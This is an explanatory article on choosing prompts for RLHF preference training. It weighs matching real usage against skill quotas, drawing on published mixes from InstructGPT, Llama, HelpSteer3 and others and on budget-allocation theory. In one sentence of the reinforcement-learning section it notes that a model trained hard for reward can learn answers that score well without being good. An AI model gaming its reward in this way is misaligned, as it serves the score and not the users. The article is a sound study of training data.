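# Choosing prompts for preference training: matching real usage or setting quotas by skill

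## Preference prompts and the two ways to choose them

Preference training adjusts a language model using people's judgements about which of its answers are better. Developers first train the model on a large body of web pages to predict the next word, but a model that predicts well may still ignore a plain instruction or make up a fact. To turn it into an assistant, developers give it a request, called a prompt, collect two or more answers, and ask a person which one is better. The records of these choices are preference data. The method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

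In preference training, developers choose the prompts before anyone judges the answers. Those prompts "dictate the training distribution of topics for the model", as Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. There are two broad ways to choose them. Developers can copy the mix of requests that users send, or they can decide in advance how many prompts each skill should get.

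### How preference training works

OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, set the pattern in 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. In the first, contractors wrote good answers, called demonstrations, to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them.

In the second step, the contractors judged answers instead of writing them, ranking four to nine of the model's answers for each of some 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. According to Lambert, the reason for the switch is that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The preferred answer may still be wrong, because the contractor only has to judge it better than the other answers shown.

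The researchers then trained a second model, the reward model, on these pairs. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score r. Training sets the scores so that the gap between two answers predicts which one a judge would choose:

probability that a judge prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores mean an even chance that A is preferred. If A scores one point higher, the chance is about 73%, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. The target is noisy, since the contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

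The third step is reinforcement learning. The algorithm draws a prompt, the model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm shifts the model towards answers that score higher. A penalty keeps the model close to its first-step version, because a model trained hard for high scores can learn to write answers that score well without being good. InstructGPT's third step used about 31,000 prompts, with the reward model scoring the answers in place of human judges. This works only to the extent that what the reward model learned from the compared prompts carries over to the new ones.

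Some teams now skip the reward model and train directly on the preferred and rejected answers, a method called direct preference optimization. Where a computer can check an answer, as in much of mathematics, the check can replace the judge. Lambert reports that by 2026 several developers were first training specialist models for separate domains and then transferring the specialists' skills to one final model. Kimi K3 used nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 used more than ten.

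A prompt set is the collection of prompts that a developer uses to gather preference data or to train on the resulting reward. Developers use prompts to collect demonstrations and comparisons, to run reinforcement learning, and to evaluate the finished model on requests it did not train on. These four sets can have different mixes of prompts. At OpenAI, contractors wrote most of the demonstration prompts, while customers supplied most of the comparison prompts and all of those for reinforcement learning and testing. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes 1.25 million reinforcement-learning prompts, most of them from open instruction datasets, and a preference evaluation that uses queries from real users. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's account of its open models, lists 227,579 prompts about using software tools in the supervised stage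 of its Instruct model, roughly a tenth of the total, and none in the preference or reinforcement-learning stages.

A developer can therefore match real usage at one stage but not at another, and a mismatch between stages can cause problems. If a third of the reinforcement-learning prompts are about medicine but almost none of the comparisons were, the reward model scores medical answers based on judgements about other subjects.

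The mix matters because reinforcement learning raises an average. With three kinds of prompt, the quantity it pushes up (leaving the penalty aside) is

average score = w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃

where each S is the average score on one kind of prompt and each w is that kind's share of the prompt set. A kind with a share of 0.005 contributes half of one percent of the weight. If the model can improve on everything at once, that small share still pulls in the right direction, only weakly. If improvements compete, the algorithm will give up a lot on the rare kind for a little on the common one.

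### Copying the traffic or fixing the shares

The mix of requests that real users send to a deployed model is its deployment distribution. Usage matching means sampling prompts so that each kind of request has the same share in the prompt set as in that distribution. *HPSv3* (2025), a project on human preferences about generated images, did this explicitly. The researchers sorted the user prompts in an existing collection, JourneyDB, into 12 classes and built their own dataset with nearly the same class shares.

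A skill quota is a share of the prompt set that the developer fixes in advance for one skill, regardless of that skill's share of usage. Quotas usually lead to upweighting, which means giving a kind of prompt a larger share of the set, or a larger weight in training, than it has in usage. The kinds upweighted most tend to come from the long tail, the many kinds of request that are each rare but together make up a noticeable part of usage.

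Suppose an assistant's traffic is 90% everyday writing, 9.5% coding, and 0.5% urgent medical questions. Its developer can afford judgements on 10,000 prompts.

| Task | Share of traffic | Prompts under usage matching | Prompts under equal quotas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday writing | 90% | 9,000 | 3,334 |
| Coding | 9.5% | 950 | 3,333 |
| Urgent medical questions | 0.5% | 50 | 3,333 |

A random sample of the traffic would contain fifty medical prompts on average, and usually between 36 and 64. Those fifty also have to cover chest pain, overdoses, a baby's fever, swallowed bleach and much else. If there are 25 such situations, all equally common, each gets two prompts on average. Instead of adding more medical prompts, the developer could count each of the fifty many times in training. That increases the penalty for mistakes on them, but the reward model still learns from only fifty medical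 prompts.

Evaluation has the same problem. Suppose the assistant answers one in ten urgent medical questions dangerously. A usage-matched test of 1,000 prompts contains about five medical ones, and with five there is a 59% chance of seeing no dangerous answers. A test with equal quotas has 333 medical prompts and should turn up about 33 dangerous answers.

The way a developer averages test scores can also reverse a decision. A traffic-weighted average counts each task in proportion to how often users request it, while an equal-weight average counts every task the same. Suppose a training change raises the writing score by 1 point, leaves coding unchanged and lowers the medical score by 50. The traffic-weighted average rises by 0.65 points, while the equal-weight average drops by just over 16. Another change raises the medical score by 20 points and lowers the writing score by 5. The traffic-weighted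 average then falls by 4.4 points, while the equal-weight average rises by 5, even though writing makes up nine requests in ten.

### The case for each side

Matching real usage trains the model on the kinds of requests people make. The developer doesn't have to list skills or decide whether coding matters more than poetry, because each kind of request is weighted by how often users make it, and the faults they meet most often get the most correction. Real prompts also have the vagueness and bad spelling that invented ones lack. Ouyang and colleagues argued that public language datasets represent real usage poorly, since researchers design them around tasks that a computer can score easily. In their tests, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a model trained on one such collection, FLAN, 78% of the time.

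That figure somewhat overstates the advantage of matching real usage. The test prompts came from the same source as InstructGPT's training prompts, and InstructGPT was also trained with reinforcement learning, while the FLAN model was not. The version of InstructGPT trained only on demonstrations beat the FLAN model only slightly, and contractors had written most of its training prompts.

A second argument for matching real usage is that a model may learn rare skills from training on common ones. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could follow instructions in French and answer questions about code, although both made up a tiny part of its fine-tuning data. If skills transfer this readily, fifty medical prompts may be plenty. The evidence is thin, though, because the researchers picked the examples by hand and did not measure the behaviour. They also noticed that the model often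 replied in English to instructions in other languages.

The argument for quotas is that a request's frequency doesn't show how much is at stake. Of every million requests the invented assistant handles, 5,000 are urgent medical questions. A dull birthday poem wastes a minute of the reader's time, but a wrong answer about an overdose can kill someone. A quota guarantees enough examples to evaluate and improve the assistant's answers to such questions, so that people with rare or dangerous problems aren't neglected because other requests are more common.

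InstructGPT also provides an example for this side. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it accepted false premises because few of its training prompts contained any, though they had not tested this. They proposed adding prompts that people write to trick the model. If they were right about the cause, InstructGPT generalized to French and code, but not to every kind of prompt that was rare in training.

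One drawback of quotas, which the table doesn't show, is that somebody must decide what counts as a skill, and the shares depend on that decision. For example, splitting "everyday writing" into letters, fiction and editing, then setting equal quotas for the five resulting tasks, gives writing 60% of the prompts instead of a third.

### Most prompt sets lie in between

A developer can combine the two columns of the table. For the invented assistant, they could set a minimum of 1,000 prompts per task and divide the rest by traffic, which would give 8,000 to writing, 1,000 to coding and 1,000 to medicine. Medicine would get twenty times as many prompts as it would under usage matching, and writing would get only a ninth fewer.

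Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, describe the same compromise for test sets on high-stakes subjects. They say a test should mirror how real users ask and also contain enough high-risk prompts to support statistical findings, and that these goals are "in genuine tension". They combine barely edited real questions, expert-written prompts for situations that ordinary queries rarely cover, and synthetic prompts that fill the remaining gaps. They warn that a set made up only of polished expert questions will miss important failures, and this warning applies to quotas in general.

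Open training sets show a similar mixture, with different emphases. *Tulu 3* (2024), an earlier recipe from the Allen Institute, describes prompts as the diverse ways users may interact with models, then selects them "to target the desired core skills" and generates new ones where public datasets fall short. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) compares the Tulu data with SmolTalk, another open set for training general assistants. Mathematics is 36% of Tulu and 23% of SmolTalk, while editing, creative writing, brainstorming and advice together make up about 30% of SmolTalk and much less of Tulu.

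*Olmo 3* justifies its Instruct model by citing studies showing that real use centres on advice and information. The reinforcement learning data for its reasoning model, however, was split roughly equally among mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. Mathematics and instruction following got slightly more because training on them seemed most effective in trial runs. How much the model improves per prompt is thus a third basis for setting shares, besides traffic and stakes.

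The developers filtered even their real chats, removing or thinning out requests for images, which the model cannot make, and excess bare greetings. In an intermediate set of 57,819 general prompts, one role-play character, Natsuki, appeared 1,284 times, and they capped every character at ten appearances. Few people would object to these steps, but each is a judgement about which uses deserve training, and usage matching is supposed to make such judgements unnecessary.

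One of three remaining disputes is how well a model handles rare requests. Supporters of usage matching expect it to apply what it learns from common requests to rare ones, while supporters of quotas expect it to fail where it has seen few examples. The answer may well vary among rare requests, since they include topics as different as French grammar and overdose advice.

Quotas can also lead to benchmark targeting. A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models, and a quota for a skill can easily become a quota for prompts like those in its benchmark. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) argues that this already happens on a large scale. When models do badly on a new benchmark, developers collect similar examples and build similar practice environments until the test looks like the training data. This may teach the model a useful skill or only raise its score.

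The last dispute concerns whose uses count. Under a quota, whoever writes the list of skills decides, while under usage matching the product's existing users do, and they may not be representative of everyone who could use it. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this problem with their own customers. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted users from a waitlist that had begun with its own employees, which biased the group towards the company's networks.

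## What developers have published about their prompt mixes

Few developers have described their prompts as fully as OpenAI did for InstructGPT in 2022. InstructGPT is also the usual example of usage matching, because customers supplied most of its comparison prompts. But OpenAI took those prompts from one part of its traffic and then removed some, so the set differs from what customers sent.

### InstructGPT's sample of its customers

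OpenAI's customers could type prompts into the Playground, a web page for trying out the models, or have their own software send requests automatically. Ouyang and colleagues used only Playground prompts, for reasons of consent. Each time someone in the Playground switched to an InstructGPT model, they saw a notice that OpenAI could train future versions on their prompts.

Sampling prompts only from the Playground affects the mix. Suppose a company wants to sort its customer emails by topic. Someone there might test a prompt twenty times in the Playground before the company's software sends it a million times. The sample can include only the twenty tests. Repetitive jobs like this are probably much rarer in InstructGPT's prompts than in OpenAI's traffic as a whole, though nobody can say by how much without production figures.

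The researchers then removed near-duplicates by looking for prompts that began with the same long stretch of text. They took at most 200 prompts from any one user and removed training prompts that contained personal information. They also asked the contractors to skip prompts whose task was very unclear.

The cap was meant to keep the use cases varied, and a cap can change their shares a lot. If one customer sends 10,000 contracts to summarize and another asks for 100 poems, summaries make up 99% of their combined traffic but only two thirds of a sample capped at 200 prompts per customer. The mix in a capped sample therefore depends more on how many customers have each use than on how many requests they send. InstructGPT's cap can have affected only the heaviest users, since the average customer supplied about five of the training prompts for comparisons and six of those for reinforcement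 learning.

Ouyang and colleagues also split the prompts by user, so nobody who supplied training prompts also supplied validation or test prompts. This prevents the model from scoring well just because it has seen a customer's habits. The split also gave the sets different balances of heavy and light users. The average customer supplied about 30 prompts in the validation sets for comparisons and reinforcement learning, but under two in the test set, so the final test came close to weighting customers equally.

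Customers could not supply the first prompts at all. Before InstructGPT, people rarely sent instructions to GPT-3, the model it was built on, and often gave it text to continue instead. One example from Ouyang and colleagues is a list of boys' names that breaks off after the number 3. To get instructions, the researchers asked contractors to write three kinds of prompt:

- Plain prompts could ask for anything, as long as the tasks were varied.
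- Few-shot prompts gave an instruction together with several worked examples of it.
- User-based prompts followed the uses that people had described when they applied for access to OpenAI's models. To protect the applicants, a separate contractor first rewrote their descriptions as vague, general tasks.

OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT on these prompts, released it in early 2021, and then collected the instructions its users sent. The mix of prompts from users therefore changed with the model. If OpenAI had matched GPT-3's usage in 2020, it would have trained on many passages to continue and few instructions. Usage matching can only copy what people ask of the current model, and they tend not to ask for things it does badly.

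The final training sets came from contractors and customers in very different proportions.

| Training step | Prompts from contractors | Prompts from customers | Customers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | 11% |
| Comparisons | 6,623 | 26,584 | 80% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 100% |

The demonstrations were less varied than they look in the first row, because the researchers built several training prompts from one instruction by changing which of its worked examples the model saw.

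Contractors sorted the comparison prompts into ten use cases. The examples below paraphrase fictional prompts that the researchers wrote to resemble real ones.

| Use case | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | Write a short story about a bear at the beach |
| Open question answering | 12.4% | Who built the Statue of Liberty? |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | List ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career |
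| Chat | 8.4% | Talk as a chatbot that answers sarcastically |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | Make a formal text more light-hearted |
| Summarization | 4.2% | Summarize a text for a second-grader |
| Classification | 3.5% | Rate how sarcastic a text is |
| Other | 3.5% | A fragment with no clear task |
| Closed question answering | 2.6% | Find the moral of a given story |
| Extraction | 1.9% | List the place names in an article |

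The reinforcement-learning prompts had a similar distribution. Even extraction, the rarest use case, would account for about 500 of the customers' comparison prompts, far more than the invented assistant's fifty medical prompts. The table doesn't separate out the scarcer kinds of prompt. More than 96% of the prompts were in English, and about 1% of the comparison prompts asked for a moral judgement.

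This caused the same problem in evaluation that the invented assistant had with medical questions. Contractors also recorded whether each answer gave harmful advice, contained violence or denigrated a protected group. In answers to customers' prompts, these faults were too rare for Ouyang and colleagues to find statistically significant differences between their models.

InstructGPT's prompts for comparisons and reinforcement learning therefore come close to matching usage, though the cap makes customers' shares somewhat more equal. Its demonstration prompts do not match usage.

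### Prompts that annotators made up

Anthropic and Meta let the people who judged the answers write the prompts as well. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) surveyed what five large companies have published about training on human preferences. He reports that in the 2022 research that led to Anthropic's first Claude model, crowdworkers asked the model to do a task, answer a question or discuss any topic that interested them. At each turn they chose one of two replies to continue with. In a separate group of conversations, crowdworkers tried to draw harmful answers out of the model and picked the more harmful of the two.

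*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta's account of its chat model, counts 122,387 comparisons about helpfulness and 43,966 about harmlessness in the data Anthropic released. The harmlessness comparisons make up 26% of the total, presumably far more than the share of ordinary users who try to provoke a chatbot. That percentage depends on how much work Anthropic commissioned for each project, so it is in effect a quota.

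Meta followed a similar procedure for Llama 2. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two versions of the model, and recorded how strongly they preferred their choice. Meta collected helpfulness and safety comparisons separately, and told safety annotators to concentrate on adversarial prompts, which are designed to provoke bad answers. In 35% of the safety comparisons, both answers were unsafe.

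Touvron and colleagues at Meta asked annotators to choose between two answers, rather than rank several as OpenAI did, mainly to collect a wider variety of prompts. An annotator who reads 18 answers can rank nine answers to each of two prompts, which yields 72 comparisons, or choose between two answers to each of nine prompts, which yields nine. Ranking produces eight times as many comparisons, but choosing between pairs covers 4.5 times as many prompts. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons using pairs.

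A set like this does not match usage, because people who write prompts for a living will probably ask for different things from people with an overdue letter to write or a program that won't run. It also doesn't follow a plan by skill, except for the split between helpfulness and safety. Within each half, the mix depends on the annotators' ideas and their guidelines. None of the examples Meta used to train the model by imitation came from its own users' data.

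Meta also set the shares of each type of data when it trained its reward models. Touvron and colleagues built one for helpfulness and another for safety, because a single model may not reward both full answers and refusals well. They trained the helpfulness model on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons and a sample of safety and public data. For the safety model, they mixed 90% safety data with 10% helpfulness data. The helpfulness data was especially useful when both answers were safe, which makes sense, since a model trained only on attempts to provoke harm has little basis for choosing between two harmless answers.

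Meta's helpfulness reward model, which was trained on a broader mix, nearly matched the safety reward model on Meta's safety test, agreeing with annotators 62.8% of the time compared with 64.5%. On the helpfulness test, the safety model agreed with annotators 56.2% of the time, not far above chance, while the helpfulness model scored 63.2%. The two models also learned from different numbers of comparisons, so the results are at most suggestive about the effect of the mix. Touvron and colleagues write that they tried various mixing recipes, but they give only the final ones.

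### Llama 3 and the unit of counting

A year later, Meta published *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which gives the share of each skill in the preference comparisons and, separately, in the supervised examples used to train the model by imitation.

| Kind of data | Share of preference comparisons | Share of supervised examples |
|---|---|---|
| General English | 81.99% | 52.66% |
| Coding | 6.93% | 14.89% |
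| Multilingual | 5.19% | 3.01% |
| Reasoning and tools | 5.89% | 21.19% |
| Exam-like questions | not listed | 8.14% |
| Long documents | not listed | 0.11% |

The share of reasoning and tools is more than three times as large in the supervised data as in the comparisons, and the share of coding is more than twice as large. Cost probably explains some of the difference. Each comparison needed a person, while Meta could generate supervised examples with its own models and check the code by running it. It made more than 2.7 million synthetic coding examples. If so, the shares partly reflect which data were cheap to make, so they are a poor guide to how much Meta valued each skill.

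"General English" is the largest category and the vaguest. It includes answering factual questions, following precise instructions, and any other English request that doesn't belong to a specific skill, so two sets could both be 82% general English and contain very different requests.

Meta's annotators compared two answers at each turn of a conversation, and each turn became a separate example, which also affects the shares. Conversations in general English averaged 4.1 turns, against 1.6 for reasoning and tools. If every turn produced one comparison, general English made up about 70% of conversations but 82% of comparisons, while reasoning and tools made up about 13% of conversations but 6% of comparisons. A developer who wants to match usage has to decide whether a user who asks five questions in a row counts once or five times.

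The table also describes the data Meta collected, which differs somewhat from the data it trained on. Meta trained Llama 3 in six rounds. In each round, it used all the comparisons collected so far for the reward model, but mainly the latest batches for direct preference optimization. For both, it discarded pairs in which the annotator only slightly preferred one answer. If coding answers tend to differ more clearly than answers to open questions, for instance, coding would have made up a larger share of the training data than of the collected data.

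Meta also changed its prompts from round to round, making them more complex as the model improved and aiming them at areas where it lagged. For mathematics, the researchers listed skills, found the ones at which the model did poorly, and asked people for questions on those. This is a strong form of skill quota, based on the model's weaknesses rather than on how often users need each skill. Olmo 3's developers instead set shares partly by how much the model improved per prompt. The two methods can produce different mixes, because extra prompts don't always help with a weakness. In the supervised data, Meta adjusted the mix in each round to raise scores on a range of benchmarks.

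Meta did explain its share of long-document data. When the researchers trained only on short examples, the model lost much of the ability to handle long documents that it had gained before post-training. They tried different amounts of long-document data and chose about 0.1%, which gave the best results on long and short tasks together.

Whether this is good evidence that a tiny share can protect a rare skill depends on how the share is measured. The average long-document example has about 38,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), while the average across all the supervised data is under 850. Long documents therefore made up about 5% of the text the model read in supervised training, but only about 0.25% of the text it learned to write, since the model learns from the answer and not from the document above it.

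Meta's preference stage contained no long-document examples, and this did no harm as long as the supervised stage had gone well. Its researchers suspected that preference training was too short to undo what the model had learned. So a skill can survive without any share of the preference prompts, at least when an earlier stage has covered it and the preference stage is short. The same may not hold for skills that depend on human judgement, such as answering someone in distress, because the comparisons may be the main source of training for them.

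### Balancing by category

The next documents put more weight on balance between categories. *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) comes from the Chinese company 01.AI. Its developers took preference prompts from public datasets covering coding, mathematics, general questions and other subjects. They then used models to help write harder prompts, combining existing ones that scored high for complexity with passages from good web pages. They sorted all the prompts by complexity, clarity of the user's intention, and domain, and used these categories to adjust the balance. They do not report the resulting shares, so readers cannot tell whether the categories were equal in size.

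Yi-Lightning ranked sixth in October 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote on pairs of answers to their own questions. It did less well on academic tests, and its developers think this is because they paid more attention to users' experience than to benchmark scores. They used synthetic prompts and prompts from public datasets rather than sampling their own users' prompts, though some of the public datasets may contain real chats. The case still suggests that a developer can aim to please users without copying the mix of things users ask.

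01.AI's developers also removed duplicates much more aggressively than OpenAI had. They compared prompts by overlapping word sequences and by similarity of meaning, and also dropped some at random. Meta did something similar with the supervised data for Llama 3. It grouped conversations by meaning and, starting with the hardest and best, kept only those sufficiently unlike the ones it had already chosen. Deduplication works directly against usage matching because it removes information about how often people make each kind of request. If a thousand people ask how to word a resignation letter, their requests will look alike, and the filter may leave only a handful.

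*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an open dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, contains 40,476 comparisons in four groups: general (46.0%), code (21.9%), multilingual (19.9%) and STEM, meaning science, technology, engineering and mathematics (12.2%). Specialists annotated every group except the general one, such as software engineers for code and people with relevant degrees for STEM. An earlier version, HelpSteer2, left out code and every language except English. The code and multilingual groups make up 42% of the new version.

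Within its groups, HelpSteer3 mostly followed usage. The researchers took the code and multilingual prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had volunteered before April 2023, and kept each language's share close to its share there. Python therefore accounts for 38.2% of the code, and Chinese for 30.2% of the multilingual data. The HPSv3 researchers did the same with classes of image prompts from JourneyDB. HelpSteer3 sets quotas for the groups and matches usage within them, a third way to combine the two approaches, besides setting a minimum per task or mixing real and synthetic prompts.

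This plan protects a group's share of the data but not the rarer languages within it. Bash, a language for controlling computers with typed commands, makes up 1.0% of the code data, or roughly 90 comparisons. Indonesian has about 170. The multilingual group's 19.9% share covers only 13 languages, which leaves out most of the world's languages, including Arabic and Hindi.

It also matters whose usage the researchers followed. People who share their chats may differ from people who don't, and ShareGPT's users were talking to the ChatGPT of early 2023. Wang and colleagues found that annotators had weaker preferences between multilingual answers than between answers in the other groups. They suggest that users in 2023 may have expected little of the model in other languages and so sent easier requests, on which the answers differed less, or that the gap may have arisen because a different company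 supplied the multilingual annotators. For the general and STEM groups, they used WildChat, a larger and newer collection, to avoid repeating prompts from HelpSteer2, and sampled it by topic and complexity.

Multilingual data makes up 19.9% of HelpSteer3 and 5.19% of Llama 3's comparisons, but the two teams may have defined the category differently. A French question about Python, for example, could count as code or as multilingual. InstructGPT's categories differ even more, because OpenAI classified requests by what the user wanted done with the text. A request to summarize a Python script would be summarization on OpenAI's list but coding on the other two. OpenAI's table has no row for coding, but customers may still have asked about code.

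### Training specialists first

*GLM-4.5* (2025), from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes training three expert models, one for reasoning, one for acting as an agent with software tools, and one for general chat. The developers then used the experts' answers to train a single model. Lambert describes later models that use the same approach with more experts.

When developers train a chat expert and a reasoning expert separately, neither one's prompts reduce the weight of the other's. But when they merge the experts, they must still decide how many examples to take from each. GLM-4.5's developers used millions of examples at this stage. They list the kinds, including mathematics, code, translation, chit-chat and long documents, but not the share of each.

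They did have to balance the examples by length of reasoning. Long reasoning helps with a hard proof but wastes time in a casual conversation, so they mixed examples that show a full train of thought with examples that go straight to the answer. Choosing only by subject would have missed this, because a model trained on the right share of casual conversation could still learn to reason at length before answering a greeting.

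The GLM team also reports that removing the half of the prompts with the shortest answers raised mathematics and science scores by 2 to 4%, even though the model trained on half as much data. Generating four answers for each remaining prompt added another 1 to 2%. The result favours upweighting hard prompts, but only in subjects where harder prompts have longer answers. Many everyday requests have short answers, and a gain in mathematics doesn't show how the same filter would affect them. The experiment also tested supervised training, not preference training.

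### Shares without reasons

Most of the large companies have published less than this, and less over time. Chalkidis checked the documents of six model families against ten questions, one of them about how the developers chose the prompts, and graded the answers from zero to four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta gave detailed accounts of their early models, but their later documents, from GPT-4 onwards in OpenAI's case, contain little or nothing about prompt selection. For Google's Gemini 1.5 he found one phrase, about aiming for "coverage of safety policies and use cases", and for Google's open Gemma models he found nothing. Alibaba gave a proper description for Qwen 2, in which a model tags instructions and the developers select for variety and complexity, but he could not tell whether it applied to the comparisons. He calls the selection of prompts "overall under-documented".

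Secrecy is one possible cause. Chalkidis suggests others: developers have shifted their attention to reasoning and tool use, may have nothing new to say about human preferences, and increasingly use models as judges. His survey covers documents up to September 2025 and leaves out DeepSeek, Kimi and the Allen Institute's open models, so it does not describe the whole field. *Tulu 3* and *Olmo 3* show that some developers still publish their mixes in detail.

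Published shares don't show which prompt mix works best, because developers rarely report the alternatives they rejected. For example, Wang and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer3 that beat the previous best by about ten percentage points on two tests of reward models. But HelpSteer3 is more than four times the size of HelpSteer2, its conversations are longer, and specialists judged more than half of it. Any of these could have produced the gain. The paper doesn't show whether HelpSteer3's 46% share of general prompts worked better than 60% would have, or whether the split merely reflects how many specialists the team could hire.

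The exceptions are small. Meta used trials to settle on 0.1% long documents, and on 10% helpfulness data for its safety model. The decision to drop prompts with short answers for GLM-4.5 also came from a trial. The developers report which option won and something about the benefit, but not the full results for the other options. The trials were meant to raise particular scores, and none tested whether the model served its users better when the training mix resembled their own prompts.

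When a developer releases its prompts, readers can sort and count them themselves. Anthropic was the only company in Chalkidis's survey to publish its preference data, about 160,000 comparisons from 2022. For the other five model families, readers have to rely on the developer's own categories, if it has published any.

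## What theory says about dividing a labelling budget

Developers' documents don't establish which mix of prompts works best, but a simple model of learning can show what the answer depends on. The first case to consider is one in which the mix makes no difference.

Reinforcement learning raises the average reward while a penalty holds the model near its starting point. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, use the standard solution to this problem. For each prompt, the ideal model gives an answer y the probability

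best probability of y = (starting probability of y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where r is the answer's reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. How often users send the prompt doesn't come into it. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either of two answers, one of them scores a point higher, and β is 1. The ideal model then gives the better answer 73% of the time, whether the prompt arrives every second or once a year.

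This holds only if the reward is correct everywhere and the model can fit each prompt separately. The reward model learns from a limited number of judgements, so its scores are less reliable on kinds of prompt it has rarely seen. All prompts also share the same parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so a change that improves birthday poems may worsen medical answers. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) describes a simple case, in which a straight line can't pass through every point on a curve and the weight on each point affects where the line misses.

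### The best split of a fixed budget

Suppose a developer can pay for judgements on N prompts and must divide them among several tasks. Four numbers describe each task:

- p is its share of usage.
- s is the cost of an error on it.
- a is its difficulty.
- b is the speed at which its error falls as prompts are added.

After n prompts the task's error is a / n^b. If b is 1, doubling the prompts halves the error. If b is 0.5, halving the error takes four times as many. The average cost of errors per request is the sum over all tasks of

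p × s × a / n^b

In the best split, the developer can't gain by moving a prompt from one task to another, so one more prompt must reduce the total by the same amount in every task. That reduction is about b × p × s × a / n^(1+b). If b is the same for all tasks, setting the reductions equal gives

n proportional to (p × s × a)^(1/(1+b))

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) proved this result in *Representation Matters* for groups of people in a training set, without weighting errors by how serious they are. That weight multiplies the usage share, so a task with 1% of usage and errors ten times as serious counts the same as a task with 10%.

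When b is 1, the formula becomes a square-root rule. With equal stakes and difficulty, a task that users request a hundredth as often as another gets a tenth as many prompts. Rolf and colleagues showed that if groups differ only in size, each group with a below-average share of the population should make up at least that share of the training data, and usually more. Small groups get extra even though the aim is the lowest average error across everyone, because a group's first few examples reduce its error the most.

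Usage matching is the best split when returns are logarithmic, the tasks improve equally fast and the stakes are equal. Logarithmic returns mean that each doubling of a task's prompts brings the same improvement. One more prompt is then worth p × s / n, so the best n is proportional to p × s, or simply to p when the stakes are equal. Returns diminish more slowly here than when b is 1, so the developer has less reason to spread the prompts evenly.

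Equal quotas minimize the average harm from errors only if p × s × a is the same for every task. For the invented assistant, if all tasks are equally difficult, a coding error would have to do about 9.5 times as much harm as a writing error, and a medical error 180 times as much. Otherwise, equal quotas need a different justification, such as protecting the worst-served task.

### Ten thousand prompts for the invented assistant

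The assistant's traffic was 90% everyday writing, 9.5% coding and 0.5% urgent medical questions. The table divides 10,000 prompts in four ways, with a and b both set to 1. The first cost column weights all errors equally, while the second weights a coding error 2 times and a medical error 100 times as heavily as a writing error.

| Way of dividing | Writing | Coding | Medicine | Cost, equal stakes | Cost, stakes 1, 2 and 100 |
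|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage matching | 9,000 | 950 | 50 | 0.00030 | 0.0103 |
| Equal quotas | 3,334 | 3,333 | 3,333 | 0.00030 | 0.00048 |
| Square root of usage | 7,150 | 2,320 | 530 | 0.00018 | 0.00115 |
| Square root of usage × stakes | 4,540 | 2,080 | 3,380 | 0.00025 | 0.00044 |

With equal stakes, usage matching and equal quotas tie, and the square-root rule gives about 40% less usage-weighted error than either. The tie holds for any three shares when b is 1, because both methods then give a total of exactly 3/N. Under usage matching, a task's error is inversely proportional to its share, so each task contributes 1/N. Under equal quotas, each task has an error of 3/N, and the shares add up to one.

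When stakes differ, matching usage gives an expected loss over twenty times that of the best split. Nearly all of the usage-matched loss of 0.0103 comes from medicine, where fifty prompts leave an error rate of 2% and each error has a weight of 100. Equal quotas give a loss only 9% above the best split's, but this depends on usage times stakes being fairly close across the three skills (0.9 for writing, 0.19 for coding and 0.5 for medicine).

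The result also depends on b. The next table gives the cost of each method as a multiple of the lowest possible cost.

| Speed of learning, b | Usage matching, equal stakes | Equal quotas, equal stakes | Usage matching, stakes 1, 2 and 100 | Equal quotas, stakes 1, 2 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 23.5 | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.37 | 3.32 | 1.06 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.38 | 1.03 |

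If errors fall slowly as labels are added and all errors are equally serious, dividing the budget in proportion to real usage is close to optimal. Slow learning also reduces the harm from ignoring how serious different errors are, because extra prompts in a high-stakes area such as medicine then help less.

In published results, reward model accuracy seems to improve slowly as preference data grows. OpenAI's *WebGPT* (2021), which trained a model to answer questions by browsing the web, reports that doubling the comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8%. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) fits accuracy on its helpfulness data with a formula that includes the term 0.015 × log(D / 80,000), where D is the number of comparisons. If the logarithm is natural, each doubling adds about one percentage point.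 The same paper reports quite different results on a dataset of summaries, so the formula may not apply to other tasks.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much a reward model improves answers, which matters more than the model's accuracy. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models on these labels, used them to pick the best of many answers, and scored the picks with the large model. The gain grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of labelled pairs. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, but a square root of the number of pairs fitted much worse.

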